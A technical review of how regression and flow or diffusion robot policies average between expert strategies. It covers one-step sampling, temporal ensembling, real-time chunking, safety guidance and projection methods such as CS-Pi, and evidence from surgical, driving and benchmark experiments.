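At each step of sampling, a diffusion model implicitly predicts the finished sample. Aithal and colleagues noticed that this prediction settles early for samples that end inside a mode, but keeps changing for those that end between modes, where the score is steep. They used the prediction's variance over a chosen range of sampling steps to flag samples likely to fall between modes.

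On the three bell curves, a threshold on this variance removed 95% of the in-between samples and kept 98% of the valid ones. It removed 96% and kept 95% on the grid of 25 peaks, and both figures were 95% on the shapes. On about 130 images of hands that the researchers labelled themselves, it removed 80% of the faulty images and kept 81% of the good ones.

A robot could use the same signal to reject a doubtful action and draw another, though this would take more computing time. Aithal and colleagues tested the signal only on numbers and images, so its accuracy for robot actions is unknown. Suppose 2.7% of samples at the obstacle would collide. If the detector worked as well as it did on the bell curves, 0.14% of the accepted actions would still collide. If it worked only as well as it did on images of hands, about 0.7% would. At that rate, a vehicle that met 100 such obstacles would have a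 roughly even chance of hitting at least one.

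## Averaging that returns when the policy runs

A policy that has learned both routes around the obstacle can still drive into it, because the program that runs the policy can bring averaging back. This can happen through how many steps the program takes from noise to action, how it joins one action chunk to the next, or how it handles an action that breaks a safety rule.

### One step from noise to action

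To save time, an engineer can make a flow policy jump from noise to action in a single step. If the network is exact, this returns the experts' average. An exact network's velocity for a noisy action x at time t is the conditional mean

v*(x, t) = E[ a − u | a_t = x ],

where a is the expert's action and u is the noise mixed with it. At t = 0, x is simply u. The training program drew u independently of the expert's action, so x gives no hint about a, and

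v*(x, 0) = E[a] − x.

Computers usually follow a velocity by *Euler steps*, which multiply the velocity by the length of the step and add the result to x. A single step of length 1 therefore outputs

x + (E[a] − x) = E[a].

The noise cancels, so every sample is the conditional mean, the same output that squared-error regression gives. When the experts are evenly split, every run ends at the centre of the obstacle.

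With two steps, some samples get round. In rescaled units, the experts are at −1 and +1 and the collision zone runs from −2/3 to +2/3. Let the starting noise be z. The first step has length ½ and goes halfway to the mean, which is 0, so it reaches z/2. At t = ½ the mixture is half noise and half action, so a mixture at x could have come from either of two bell curves, centred on −½ and +½, each with a standard deviation of ½. Bayes' rule then gives

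E[ a | x ] = tanh(2x).

The second step moves all the way to this mean. Substituting x = z/2 gives an output of tanh(z), which lies in the collision zone whenever z is between −0.805 and +0.805. The policy's output now varies with the noise, but 58% of draws from a standard bell curve still lead to a collision.

The last Euler step always lands on a conditional mean, however many steps come before it, but with more steps there is less left to average by then. Repeating the calculation for more steps gives these collision rates:

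| Euler steps | Samples that collide |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 4 | 6% |
| 5 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.014% |

The figures assume that the network matches the exact formula and that experts never vary within a route. A trained network is smoother than the formula, so with ten steps it can leave far more than 0.014% of its samples between the modes.

### Large robot models that need only one step

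Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues (2026), in *When One Step Is Enough*, tested whether large robot policies need more than one step. They ran six vision-language-action models, with 450 million to 4.7 billion parameters, and a smaller baseline, DiT. Each ran with its usual 4 to 10 steps and with a single step, from matched starting conditions. In 23 of 36 comparisons in simulation, success rates were equivalent to within 3 percentage points. Several steps did better in 4 comparisons, one step in 2, and 7 were inconclusive. Over 4,800 runs on a real arm, no model's overall success rate changed by more than 3.8 points. With one step, the models produced a chunk 1.6 to 4.8 times faster.

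This doesn't contradict the proof. If the experts' actions at an observation form a single tight group, their mean is a good action and one step is enough to reach it. Sujit and colleagues cite earlier work that found little multimodality in robot datasets. In their own experiments, one step matched multiple steps more reliably when the model was larger, started from a network pretrained on images and text, or was fine-tuned for longer. A network that extracts more information from the camera images may have less ambiguity to average over, but the experiments don't separate this explanation from others.

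They did rule out a simpler explanation, that models with straighter paths from noise to action lose less because a single Euler step is accurate on a straight path. DiT and the largest model, XR-0, had almost equally straight paths. But on LIBERO-10, a set of ten longer tabletop tasks in simulation, one step cut DiT's success from 68.4% to 53.8% and left XR-0's almost unchanged, at 97.4% compared with 96.8%.

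Their most relevant test for mode averaging is D3IL Avoiding, a simulated task with 24 valid routes and four demonstrations of each. Cutting π0.5, a large model, from ten steps to one lowered its success rate only from 88.5% to 87.0%, but the number of routes among its successful runs fell from 19 to 8. Three other models took the same route in every successful run, and succeeded at least 99.5% of the time. The proof predicts this loss of variety, since an exact one-step policy ignores its noise. The high success rates show that a policy with one output per observation can get through a task with many routes. This may be because these policies chose a new chunk after every ten actions. A small average movement at the start may take the robot to a position from which most of the demonstrations agree.

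The success rates also depend on when training stops. Sujit and colleagues list results on this task for 16 saved versions of their models. Using one step gave a lower success rate than using several in nine versions and a higher rate in six. DiT's one-step success rate rose from 4.0% after 10,000 training steps to 100% after 50,000, while its ten-step rate fell from 76.5% to 70.0%. An engineer who switches a model to one step therefore has to test the particular version being used.

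### Averaging a left plan with a right plan

A policy that outputs chunks might predict 16 actions but plan again after every 2, so seven or eight chunks contain a prediction for the same moment. *Temporal ensembling*, which the designers of ACT introduced to smooth the motion, averages these predictions. Jiang (2026), in *Median Temporal Ensembling*, writes the action at time τ as

â(τ) = Σ_i w_i a_i(τ), with w_i = exp(−m · age_i) / Σ_j exp(−m · age_j).

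Here a_i(τ) is the prediction from chunk i, age_i is how many chunks ago the policy made it, and m is usually 0.01. With eight predictions, the oldest has 93% of the newest one's weight, so the result is close to a plain average.

Suppose the four older chunks pass the obstacle on the left at −1.5 m and the four newer ones pass on the right at +1.5 m. The ensemble's path is then 3 cm right of centre, and the vehicle crashes even though every path the policy sampled was safe. A collision occurs even if only two of the eight predictions disagree with the rest. If only one disagrees, the vehicle gets past with about 12 cm to spare. How often predictions split like this depends on how soon the vehicle's position determines which side the policy picks, since new chunks should go left once the vehicle has clearly swung left.

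Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, illustrate the problem with one plan that goes above an obstacle and another that goes below it. Interpolating between the two reduces the sudden acceleration but produces poor actions. In *SEAM*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared four methods by running π0.5 on LIBERO-10 with 130 episodes per task. Temporal ensembling gave the smoothest motion but cut the success rate from 94.8% to 82.7%.

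That drop may have little to do with modes. The ensembling version replanned at every time step, while the ordinary version carried out ten actions from each chunk. Sujit and colleagues found that replanning after every action, without ensembling, lowered π0.5's success on the same ten tasks from 94.4% to 85.6%. They may have used a different version of the model, but the size of their drop suggests that frequent replanning could account for much of the drop seen with ensembling.

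Old predictions can also be poor even when they follow the same strategy as newer ones. The oldest prediction in an ensemble comes from the far end of its chunk, which the policy predicted before seeing how the robot's recent movements turned out. *Mixture of Horizons in Action Chunking* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that training a policy to predict longer chunks helped on long tasks but made fine movements less precise. Averaging in predictions made far ahead could therefore spoil a delicate grasp even if every chunk took the same route.

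Combining predictions can also help. Jing and colleagues trained a network to make predictions over several chunk lengths at once and add them up with learned weights. This raised π0.5's average success on LIBERO from 97.7% to 99.0%, and a regression policy's from 95.2% to 96.4%. Here every prediction comes from the same observation, and training penalises errors in the weighted sum. In a flow policy, the method also sums velocities during sampling, before there are finished left and right plans to blend. It can also carry out actions only for as long as the predictions roughly agree, then plan again.

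Jiang replaces the weighted mean with the median of each coordinate, which stays with the majority at the obstacle. With four predictions on each side, however, the usual median is the midpoint of the two middle values, which is again the centre of the obstacle. Jiang also tests choosing the prediction closest to all the others, which always gives an action that the policy planned. On undisturbed data, the median and the mean had the same success rate in five of eight set-ups and differed by at most 7 points in the rest. If the mean had often been blending separate strategies in those set-ups, the median would probably have beaten it by more. Jiang also reports that the designers of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, tried ensembling, found that it hurt performance, and instead discarded the unused part of each chunk.

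### Changing plan between chunks

Discarding the old chunk avoids averaging but allows mode switching. The policy draws fresh noise for each chunk, so one chunk can start to go left and the next can go right. If the policy draws three chunks before the vehicle's position commits it to one side, and each chunk is equally likely to go left or right, three quarters of the runs will contain at least one switch. Carrying out more of each chunk gives the policy fewer chances to switch but makes the vehicle slower to react to anything new.

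Zhan and colleagues measured how abruptly π0.5's commands changed on LIBERO-10. Their measure averaged 0.195 at the boundaries between chunks and 0.094 inside them. Some of this roughness may come from chunks that follow the same route from slightly different positions, which Zhan and colleagues count as a separate fault.

Computing delay makes the joins between chunks worse. A robot that waits for a large policy to produce a chunk will pause. If it keeps moving instead, the start of the new chunk is out of date by the time it arrives. In the illustration by Black and colleagues, the delay is seven time steps, so the robot has carried out seven more actions of the upper plan by the time the lower plan is available. Switching to the lower plan at that point would need an acceleration unlike any in the demonstrations.

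Their remedy, *real-time chunking* (RTC), treats the new chunk like a picture with a missing part. The robot is certain to carry out the next few actions of the old chunk while it waits, so RTC holds those fixed and has the policy fill in a continuation that fits them. Fixing only these actions was often too weak to keep the policy on one plan, especially when the delay was short. RTC therefore also pulls the new chunk towards the rest of the old one, with weights that fall over time. For a chunk of H actions, a delay of d steps and s new actions beyond the end of the old chunk, the weight on action i is

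- W_i = 1 for i < d,
- W_i = c_i (e^(c_i) − 1)/(e − 1) for d ≤ i < H − s, where c_i = (H − s − i)/(H − s − d + 1),
- W_i = 0 for i ≥ H − s.

With H = 16, d = 4 and s = 5, the first four actions have a weight of 1. The weight then falls to 0.71 for the fifth action, 0.19 for the eighth and 0.01 for the eleventh, which is the last to overlap the old chunk. The policy can therefore adjust the later part of its plan to what it now observes, while the early part stays close to the old route.

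At each sampling step, RTC estimates the finished chunk, compares it with the old plan and adds a correction to the velocity. This works on existing flow policies without retraining. With RTC, a real two-armed robot running π0.5 completed the same motion in 20% less time than when it waited for each chunk, and it could light a match with delays of more than 300 milliseconds.

Zhan and colleagues compared RTC with their own method, SEAM, which also pulls a new chunk towards the unused part of the old one but uses a simpler correction.

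| Method on LIBERO-10 | Success | Abruptness at boundaries | Relative sampling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain π0.5 | 94.8% | 0.195 | 1.00 |
| Temporal ensembling | 82.7% | 0.031 | 1.00 per chunk |
| RTC | 95.1% | 0.090 | 1.22 |
| SEAM | 95.7% | 0.141 | 1.01 |

RTC and SEAM made the joins smoother without clearly changing the success rate. With 1,300 episodes per method, a difference of less than one point could easily be due to chance. Switching between strategies therefore probably caused few of π0.5's failures on these tasks. A fast-moving vehicle, though, has less room to recover from a switch than an arm above a table.

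### Starting from the previous plan

RTC corrects the samples as the policy draws them. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *WarmPrior*, change where sampling starts. Instead of pure noise, WarmPrior begins from a recent plan with some noise added:

a₀ = μ + σε,

where ε is standard noise and σ sets its scale. In one version, μ is the chunk the robot has just carried out. In the other, called Preview, the policy predicts two chunks' worth of actions, carries out the first half, and uses the second half as μ next time. During training there is no earlier forecast to use, so Preview starts from the expert's true actions plus noise.

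This changes the one-step calculation because the starting point now carries information about the expert's choice. With the experts at −1 and +1, one exact Euler step from x gives tanh(x/σ²) instead of zero. Suppose the last forecast was to pass on the left, at −1. With σ = 1, 58% of samples pass safely on the left, 39% collide and the rest pass on the right. With σ = 0.5, only about 5% collide and fewer than 1% pass on the right. Reducing the noise keeps the policy closer to its previous plan but makes it less free to change. Kang and colleagues describe σ as a control for this trade-off, and use 1.0 for Preview.

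A chunk also gives more evidence of the side than a single number does. If all eight actions in a chunk lie on the same side, each with its own noise, the collision rate at σ = 1 falls to about 0.5%. But the first chunk of a run has no predecessor, so WarmPrior starts it from ordinary noise, and one exact step from that noise still returns the average.

Kang and colleagues tested both versions on 13 combinations of simulated task and sensor input, each with nine, three and one sampling steps. Success rose in 77 of the 78 comparisons, and the gains were generally largest with one step. On a task where two arms pass an object, with demonstrations from several people, Preview raised success from 23.3% to 34.5% with one step and from 16.3% to 24.3% with nine. Both versions also did better than the ordinary policy on all four tasks with a real arm.

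Preview also straightened the paths from noise to action. On a task of fitting a square nut onto a peg, it cut their curvature by 44% when the demonstrations came from several people and by 20% when they came from a single proficient one. Averaging over different styles would produce this pattern, but the groups of demonstrators also differed in skill. A shorter distance from start to finish alone helps even when there is only one strategy, so the higher success rates don't show how often the ordinary policy had been averaging or switching.

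### Safety guidance that judges an average

A robot may have to obey a constraint that was absent from its demonstrations, such as avoiding a wine glass left beside a drawer. *Gradient guidance* handles this during sampling. The engineer writes a function L that rises as the arm approaches the glass, and the program pushes each sampling step towards lower values of L.

The cost applies to finished actions, but halfway through sampling the program has only a noisy one. Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani (2026), in *CS-Pi*, explain how guidance gets round this. Ideally it would average the gradient of the cost over every finished action that the noisy one could still become. That is intractable, so guidance takes the gradient at the average of those actions instead:

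E[ ∇L(a) | a_t ] ≈ ∇L( E[ a | a_t ] ).

A single Euler step from a_t to the end would land on the average on the right. While either of two routes is still possible, this average lies between them.

Halfway through sampling, a noisy action at the obstacle might be slightly left of centre, at x = −0.1. The average of its possible outcomes is tanh(−0.2), or about 0.3 m left of the centre. Guidance treats this average as a collision with the obstacle, although both actions the sample could become would avoid it. If a parked lorry blocks the left-hand route, the average is well clear of the lorry, so a cost that applies only near the lorry doesn't push the sample away, although the sample has a 60% chance of ending there. The cost starts to push only when the sample has nearly settled on the left.

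Bhattacharya and colleagues bound the error in the gradient by

(L_H / 2) × tr Cov( a | a_t ),

where L_H limits how fast the curvature of the cost can change, and the second factor is the spread of the possible actions. A cost that rises sharply at the edge of an obstacle makes the first factor large, and an undecided policy makes the second one large. For a quadratic cost, L_H is zero and the substitution is exact. RTC relies on the same estimate of the finished chunk, but it penalises squared distance from the old plan, so this particular error doesn't arise there.

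In one example, a robot arm had to reach a point while holding its gripper at a preferred angle. Two sets of joint angles put the gripper within 0.02 mm of the same position, but their average put it 31 cm away, much as Bishop's least-squares network missed by averaging elbow positions. At its best setting, gradient guidance met both the position and the angle in 6.7% of runs, compared with 65.6% for the method Bhattacharya and colleagues propose.

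### The nearest safe action

*Projection* waits until sampling has finished. If the action breaks the constraint, the program replaces it with the nearest action that doesn't:

P(a) = argmin over a′ in C of ‖a′ − a‖,

where C is the safe set. If the engineer has described C correctly and the program finds the true minimum, the result is always safe.

The projected action may still be one that no expert would take. Suppose the policy has chosen −1.5 m, and the parked lorry makes every path from −2.6 m to −1 m unsafe, next to the original collision zone. The nearest safe path is at −2.6 m, just beyond the lorry, perhaps on the pavement. The right-hand route that half the experts used is 3 m away, so projection does not select it. The distance calculation does not include where experts drove. For a robot arm, the nearest safe movement may avoid a glass but no longer reach the drawer.

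*Rejection sampling* draws actions from the policy until one is safe, so the result is always something the policy would do. If the left is blocked, the program keeps drawing until it gets a path to the right. This takes two draws on average if half the samples go right, but a thousand if 0.1% of samples are safe.

CS-Pi combines the two. It projects an unsafe action onto the safe set and measures how far it had to move, δ. Instead of carrying out the projected action, it mixes in some noise and runs the rest of the sampling again from time

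n = k / (k + δ),

where k is a constant that the engineer chooses. An action that needed a large correction gets more noise, which gives the policy a better chance of changing to another route. If the new action is unsafe, the cycle repeats. With very small k the method becomes rejection sampling, and with very large k it becomes projection. If no action is safe after a set number of cycles, the program can project the last one and use that.

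### Changing to the route that is still open

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested whether this lets a policy change modes. They trained a flow policy on two groups of points in a plane, centred at −1.2 and +1.2, and placed a disc over the left group. Of 500 initial samples, 241 fell in the blocked group. CS-Pi moved 85.9% of these to the right-hand group, and rejection sampling moved 92.5%. Projection moved none, leaving them at the edge of the disc, about three standard deviations from the centre of the group. Two methods that apply safety corrections during sampling also moved none in their main settings. All five methods returned a safe point every time, so a test that counted only violations would have rated them equal. CS-Pi used about as much computation as rejection sampling here, because about half of the policy's initial samples were already safe.

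In a harder simulated task, a seven-joint arm had to move a cube from a shelf to a table, with obstacles that were absent from training. A run counted as a safe success if the arm placed the cube without touching anything it shouldn't.

| Method | Safe success | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.3% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| Gradient guidance | 32.0% | 32.0% | 0.7% |
| Projection | 55.3% | 58.7% | 6.0% |
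| CS-Pi | 81.3% | 84.7% | 3.3% |

Guidance almost never caused a collision. It failed because it pushed the arm away from the cube as well as from the obstacles, and projection often did the same. An unsuitable correction can therefore prevent the robot from completing its task even when it keeps the robot safe.

The 81.3% somewhat overstates CS-Pi's performance. Four further evaluations with the same value of k averaged 75.8%. CS-Pi also ended with a projection when its cycles ran out, which none of the other methods did, and without that step its success rate was 74.0%. Both figures are still well above projection's 55.3%.

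The shelf result is also weak evidence about changing modes. With the chosen k of 50, CS-Pi added so little noise that each new action stayed close to the projected one. Most of the gain probably came from replacing awkward projected movements with similar ones the policy would make, rather than from finding another route.

In tests on a real arm, the π0.5 policy had to pick up an apple and put it on a plate. CS-Pi succeeded safely in 55% of 20 trials, projection in 40%, guidance in 25% and the uncorrected policy in 10%. The gap between CS-Pi and projection is three trials, too few to establish which is better. A camera system estimated the obstacles only once, at the start of each run, so the tests did not cover moving objects. In the 4.8% of chunks where CS-Pi fell back on projection, the solver did not find a fully safe action, and the corrected movement typically still overlapped an obstacle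 by about 1 cm.

CS-Pi checks one chunk at a time, so the vehicle could choose a chunk that is safe for the next second but leads into a gap that closes further on. CS-Pi has no way to recover from that mistake. RTC could make it harder to undo, because it pulls each new chunk towards the old plan even if that plan is now blocked. An engineer who uses both would need to weaken that pull when the route ahead becomes blocked.

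## How often averaging causes failures in practice

Regression policies can fail every time on tasks that researchers designed to allow several strategies. They do about as well as generative policies on most standard robot benchmarks, because the recordings behind those benchmarks rarely contain conflicting actions for the same situation.

### A surgical task with two safe grasps

Datres and colleagues tested a surgical robot on a model of the human abdomen. The robot had to grasp a piece of bowel and move it aside while avoiding a sensitive area, such as a tumour. Each side of this area had a safe place to grasp, and the demonstrators used each side in 45 of the 90 recordings. The policies received the position of the instrument's tip and the state of its gripper, predicted ten movements, carried out two and then planned again.

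Each policy had 20 trials:

| Policy | Grasped the sensitive area | Succeeded | Sides used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 20 | 0 | Neither |
| Flow matching | 1 | 19 | Both |
| CVAE with a learned prior | 2 | 17 | Both |
| Autoencoder that had collapsed | 2 | 17 | One |

Comparing regression with the collapsed autoencoder comes closest to isolating the effect of averaging. Both policies used the same recordings, processed observations the same way and had nearly the same action network. Each produced only one path, and they differed mainly in whether that path led to a safe place or between the two safe places. Flow matching differed from regression in more ways, since it used a different network and ran it ten times per plan.

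Twenty trials are enough to establish this gap, because a policy with no successes in 20 could have a true success rate of up to about 17%, while one with 17 successes could have a rate anywhere from 62% to 97%. But the difference between 17 and 19 successes could easily be due to chance.

The even split made the task especially hard for regression. Datres and colleagues give the regression policy the same type of loss as their latent-variable policies, which used absolute error. If the regression policy also used absolute error, the exact tie mattered, because at 50/50 neither side has a lower average error than the middle. With 60 recordings on one side and 30 on the other, it might have learned to use the majority's side. Under squared error, it would still have produced actions between the two sides.

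Frequent replanning did not prevent failure here, although it may have done so in the D3IL Avoiding task, where policies with one output per observation often succeeded. Once the instrument moved to one side, the regression policy could have used its position to choose a strategy, but it ended at the sensitive area in every trial.

The four navigation tasks on which regression never succeeded were even more demanding. Each had 1,000 demonstrations from the same starting picture, divided evenly among 2, 4 or 16 routes, and the policy could not replan. The tasks were feasible, since the generative policies succeeded in 57% to 100% of runs with two routes and 67% to 96% with four. These results show what regression does when every training example conflicts with others, but not how often that happens in real recordings.

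### Evidence from driving

*VADv2* argues that regression could blend two reasonable manoeuvres into a dangerous one, but this argument does not establish how often such blending causes crashes. In *Diffusion-2BC*, Machado and Antonelo (2026) compared methods more directly by training a squared-error policy, a diffusion policy and a combination of the two on the same demonstrations.

In their simplest test, Claw, the policy is given a small picture containing one or more toy shapes and picks a point, which is correct if it lies on any shape. The average of points on two separate shapes can fall on the background between them. With 20,000 training examples, the regression policy's points were on average 4.02 units from the nearest shape, compared with 0.68 for diffusion. The policy picks only one point per attempt, so errors can't compound, and averaging is a likely cause of much of the difference.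 However, the test used only seven pictures, and taking 300 samples per picture adds no information about regression, which returns the same point every time.

For the main driving test, Machado and Antonelo recorded an automatic controller on 34 routes through a town in the CARLA simulator. They left the planned route out of the policy's overhead view, so similar views of a junction could be paired with different turns. Each policy drove repeatedly from one starting point until it committed an infraction or otherwise ended the run. The table gives the highest average distances among the saved versions tested in each town, in the simulator's units.

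| Policy | Training town | New town |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 125 | 71 |
| Diffusion | 52 | 166 |
| Diffusion with an added regression loss | 305 | 384 |

The regression model drove more than twice as far as the plain diffusion model in the training town, but less than half as far in the new town. If averaging at junctions had been the main cause of failure, regression should have done worse in both towns. The distances also don't show whether a run ended at a junction, with the car between two roads, or on a bend where every demonstration agreed.

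A second experiment, in which the planned route was visible and the policy had no turn to choose, gives another reason for caution. Regression policies still completed only 83% of the allowed driving time on average, while both diffusion policies completed all of it. Diffusion therefore had an advantage even without competing routes. The policies used the same design for their image-processing layers, but regression passed the result to a simple stack of layers and diffusion passed it to a transformer. Either the transformer or diffusion's repeated computation could account for the difference.

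During training, the combined policy had a second output that learned to predict the expert's action by regression, and its loss helped shape the shared image-processing layers. Machado and Antonelo removed that output before driving, so the car never carried out an averaged action. A squared-error loss can therefore be useful during training even when experts disagree, as long as its prediction does not control the vehicle.

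None of these drives included other traffic, so they provide little evidence about half-finished overtaking or merging. In the test without a visible route, the simulator also did not end runs for passing red lights or stop signs. Other researchers measured collisions in CARLA traffic and found that blending speeds reduced them.

### Regression and flow policies with the same network

Earlier comparisons often gave the generative policy a newer, more capable network than the regression policy. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) removed this difference by training the networks used in flow policies to predict the expert's action in one pass, with the noise input fixed at zero. They then compared regression and flow on 28 common benchmarks, using three network designs and, for a large set of language-guided tasks, the pretrained robot model π0.

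When each method used its best network, flow outperformed regression by more than 5% on only a handful of tasks. These tasks required high precision. In Tool-Hang, for example, a robot has to make a precise insertion. The choice of network often mattered more than the choice between regression and flow. There was no substantial gap between the two methods on Push-T, long a standard example of a task with two strategies.

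Pan and colleagues then tested whether the flow policies were using several modes at all, in situations where a choice between actions seemed most likely. In Push-T, they placed the robot on the block's axis of symmetry, where it could go round either side. In Kitchen, where a simulated arm performs household tasks in various orders, they used a starting state with several possible first tasks. In Tool-Hang, they used the moment before insertion, when human demonstrators paused for different lengths of time. In each case the policies' samples formed a single cluster, and in Push-T they all went to the same side.

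They also replaced the sampled action with the mean of 64 samples:

| Action carried out | Push-T | Kitchen | Tool-Hang |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Sample from zero noise | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Mean of 64 samples | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.76 |

Averaging the policy's samples lowered the scores by only 0.02 to 0.04. If the policy had often been choosing between separate modes, averaging should have caused many failures.

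This test measures variety in the trained policy, which may be narrower than that of the demonstrations. A flow policy that had lost one side of Push-T would pass the test, and *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* found that diffusion policies do lose one side on that task. The result shows that the flow policy did not need several modes to succeed, but it doesn't show that the experts had only one.

### Training on an expert who never varies

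To remove disagreement from the data, Pan and colleagues recorded runs from a trained flow policy with its noise fixed at zero, so this "expert" always acted the same way in the same state. They then trained new policies on those runs and averaged the policies' success over three network designs.

| Demonstrations | Flow | Regression | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human recordings | 78% | 58% | 20 points |
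| Recordings of the deterministic policy | 72% | 64% | 8 points |

Flow was still ahead, so Pan and colleagues conclude that hidden disagreement cannot explain the whole gap, though they allow that it may explain some of it. The gap shrank by 12 points, more than half, so hidden disagreement could explain much of it. However, the two sets of recordings differ in other ways. A trained network may move more regularly than a person and visit different states, which could also make its behaviour easier to copy by regression.

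Training with absolute error instead of squared error moves the prediction from the mean to the median. On Tool-Hang, this change raised one regression network's best success rate from 50% to 76% but lowered another's from 73% to 71%. On LIBERO-10, it lowered the success rate of a regression version of π0 from 78.0% to 62.4%. If averaging between separate strategies had been regression's main problem in all these cases, absolute error should have helped more consistently, at least where one strategy was more common.

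Pan and colleagues also tried adding disagreement to the demonstrations. They made a policy pause occasionally while it recorded them, so that similar states were sometimes followed by movement and sometimes by waiting. With one network, regression then reached 80% success and flow 74%. But the average of moving and waiting is usually just slow movement, so this disagreement is mild, and the experiment does not test what happens when the averaged action hits something.

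### A two-pass policy as an alternative explanation

Pan and colleagues attribute flow's remaining advantage to two features of its training. The network refines its answer in several passes, each with its own training target, and it learns from inputs that contain noise. To test this, they built a *minimal iterative policy* (MIP) with only two passes. Its training minimises

E[ ‖π(o, 0, 0) − a‖² + ‖π(o, 0.9a + 0.1z, 0.9) − a‖² ],

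where o is the observation, a is the expert's action and z is random noise. The last input tells the network which pass it is performing. When the robot runs, the first pass predicts an action from the observation alone. The second receives 0.9 times that prediction and corrects it, with no added noise.

MIP succeeded in 80% of Tool-Hang runs, about as often as flow. A version with noise but only one pass and a version with two passes but no noise each succeeded in 54%. When Pan and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on LIBERO, MIP scored 82.2% on LIBERO-10, flow scored 81.6%, and squared-error regression scored 78.0%. MIP gives one action per observation and does not learn the distribution of expert actions, so Pan and colleagues think learning that distribution contributes least to flow's success.

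MIP's success does not by itself rule out averaging as a cause of regression's failures, because its second pass can undo an average. Suppose 51% of the experts in the obstacle example pass on the left, at −1 in rescaled units, and the rest pass on the right, at +1. An exact first pass outputs the mean, −0.02. The second pass receives −0.018 and must estimate the expert action behind that input. The noise in training was so small that even this slight lean makes the left much more likely, and an exact second pass outputs −0.93. The vehicle then passes 1.39 m left of the centre and misses the obstacle. MIP would still crash only if the split were almost perfectly even.

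A trained network may not do this. During training, the second pass would almost always receive inputs near −0.9 or +0.9, so its response near zero would depend on how it generalises. But the calculation shows that a policy can avoid averaging by choosing the majority's action, without representing both strategies.

Pan and colleagues propose that repeated passes keep actions closer to those that experts took in similar states, even after the robot has drifted away from the demonstrations. They call this *manifold adherence* and acknowledge that they do not know what causes it. In one of their illustrations, a flow policy on Push-T sampled paths that collided with the block when it used fewer passes, and paths that went around the side when it used more. They present this as an example of manifold adherence, but averaging paths around the two sides would also produce a path straight at the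 block.

### Sparse data and steep policies

Pan and colleagues suggest that a regression policy can learn from experts who vary without averaging their actions, because the experts' different choices rarely occur in almost exactly the same state. A robot's observation contains many numbers and a typical dataset has a few hundred demonstrations, so two states are unlikely to match that closely. The network can therefore learn to go left from one state and right from another, even if the difference between them was accidental.

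Such a policy has to change its action sharply between nearby states. Pan and colleagues tested this by nudging the robot slightly and measuring how much the policy's output changed. Regression policies were more sensitive than flow policies in all five comparisons, including 0.90 versus 0.45 on one version of Push-T and 14.07 versus 12.43 on Kitchen. So regression policies could switch between actions at least as sharply as flow policies.

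The robot's behaviour in Kitchen fits this explanation. Over 1,000 runs, regression and flow completed the household tasks in similarly varied orders. A regression policy can give only one action for each observation, so its variety came from differences in the observations. Datres and colleagues found the same in UR3 BlockPush, a simulated task in which a robot pushes two blocks to two targets in either order. Their regression policy used both orders about equally often and reached 1.99 of the 2 goals on average.

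A continuous policy of this kind still outputs in-between actions in a narrow band of states, as with the consistent expert at the obstacle. An ordinary test can easily miss those states.

### Counting modes in the recordings

Datres and colleagues estimated how much conflict the recordings contain. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose a recorded state and find similar states in other demonstrations, taking at most one from each.
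2. Collect the next 10 or 30 actions from each match, and compress each sequence into two numbers that capture most of the variation.
3. Fit a mixture of Gaussians to the states and action sequences together, then calculate the distribution of actions at the chosen state. This allows for differences in action that come only from small differences in state.
4. Draw 4,096 samples from that distribution and move each one uphill to a peak.
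5. Count the peaks that attract at least 2.5% of the samples.

On the navigation tasks, where the true counts were 2, 4, 16 and 16, the method returned 2.00, 4.00, 15.97 and 15.92. On the robot datasets, Datres and colleagues averaged the count over states from throughout the demonstrations. The last two columns below give the final scores of their own regression and flow policies, which used different networks.

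| Dataset | Modes, next 10 actions | Modes, next 30 actions | Regression | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 1.014 | 1.027 | 93.6% | 92.3% |
| Meta-World | 1.037 | 1.067 | 57.7% | 34.1% |
| Push-T | 1.068 | 1.005 | 0.72 of 1 | 0.83 of 1 |
| UR3 BlockPush | 1.136 | 1.164 | 1.99 of 2 | 0.47 of 2 |
| Kitchen | 1.143 | 1.231 | 2.76 of 4 | 2.53 of 4 |
| Tissue grasping | 1.468 | 2.267 | 0% | 95% |

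(The Push-T and Kitchen scores are for policies that received positions instead of images. The flow policy for UR3 BlockPush got worse late in training, after reaching 1.61.)

Regression failed badly on tasks where the count was clearly above one, but it was competitive on most of the others. Datres and Pan and their colleagues therefore largely agree about the standard benchmarks. Their results conflict with the older assumption that generative policies did better on these tasks because the demonstrations contained several strategies.

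### What an average count can hide

An average close to one mode per state can still include some ambiguous states. If every ambiguous state in Push-T had two modes, an average of 1.068 would mean that about 7% of states were ambiguous. A long drive with one obstacle could produce a similar average, even though the obstacle is where averaging would cause a crash. Datres and colleagues note that ambiguity may be concentrated at the start of a task or at branching points, after which each strategy continues in only one way.

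Sparse data can also lower the count. With a stricter definition of "similar", the Kitchen estimate fell to 1.000 at both lengths. The likely reason is that Kitchen's state has 30 numbers, which left few demonstrations with neighbours close enough to compare. A count of one can therefore mean that experts agreed or that no two of them were recorded in the same situation. A regression policy has little to average in either case, but more demonstrations could reveal a conflict in the second.

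The estimates can also be too high. For tissue grasping, a task designed to have two modes, the longer sequences gave 2.267. That excess of 0.267 is larger than the 0.231 by which the Kitchen estimate exceeds one, so the Kitchen estimate is weak evidence that the task has more than one mode.

Strategies can begin with the same movements and diverge later, so a policy that predicts longer chunks may face more conflict in the same recordings. The effect isn't universal, since the Push-T count fell as the sequences grew longer.

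Performance also depends on how many predicted actions the robot carries out before replanning. Datres and colleagues trained policies on Push-T to predict 30 actions. When the robot carried out five at a time, regression scored 0.749 and flow 0.808. When it carried out all thirty, regression fell to 0.326 and flow to 0.615. Averaging that frequent replanning had concealed could explain regression's larger drop, but the estimated number of modes at that length was 1.005, which makes this doubtful. On Kitchen, both methods fell to about 1 of 4 goals with thirty actions, so long stretches without new observations are harmful in themselves.

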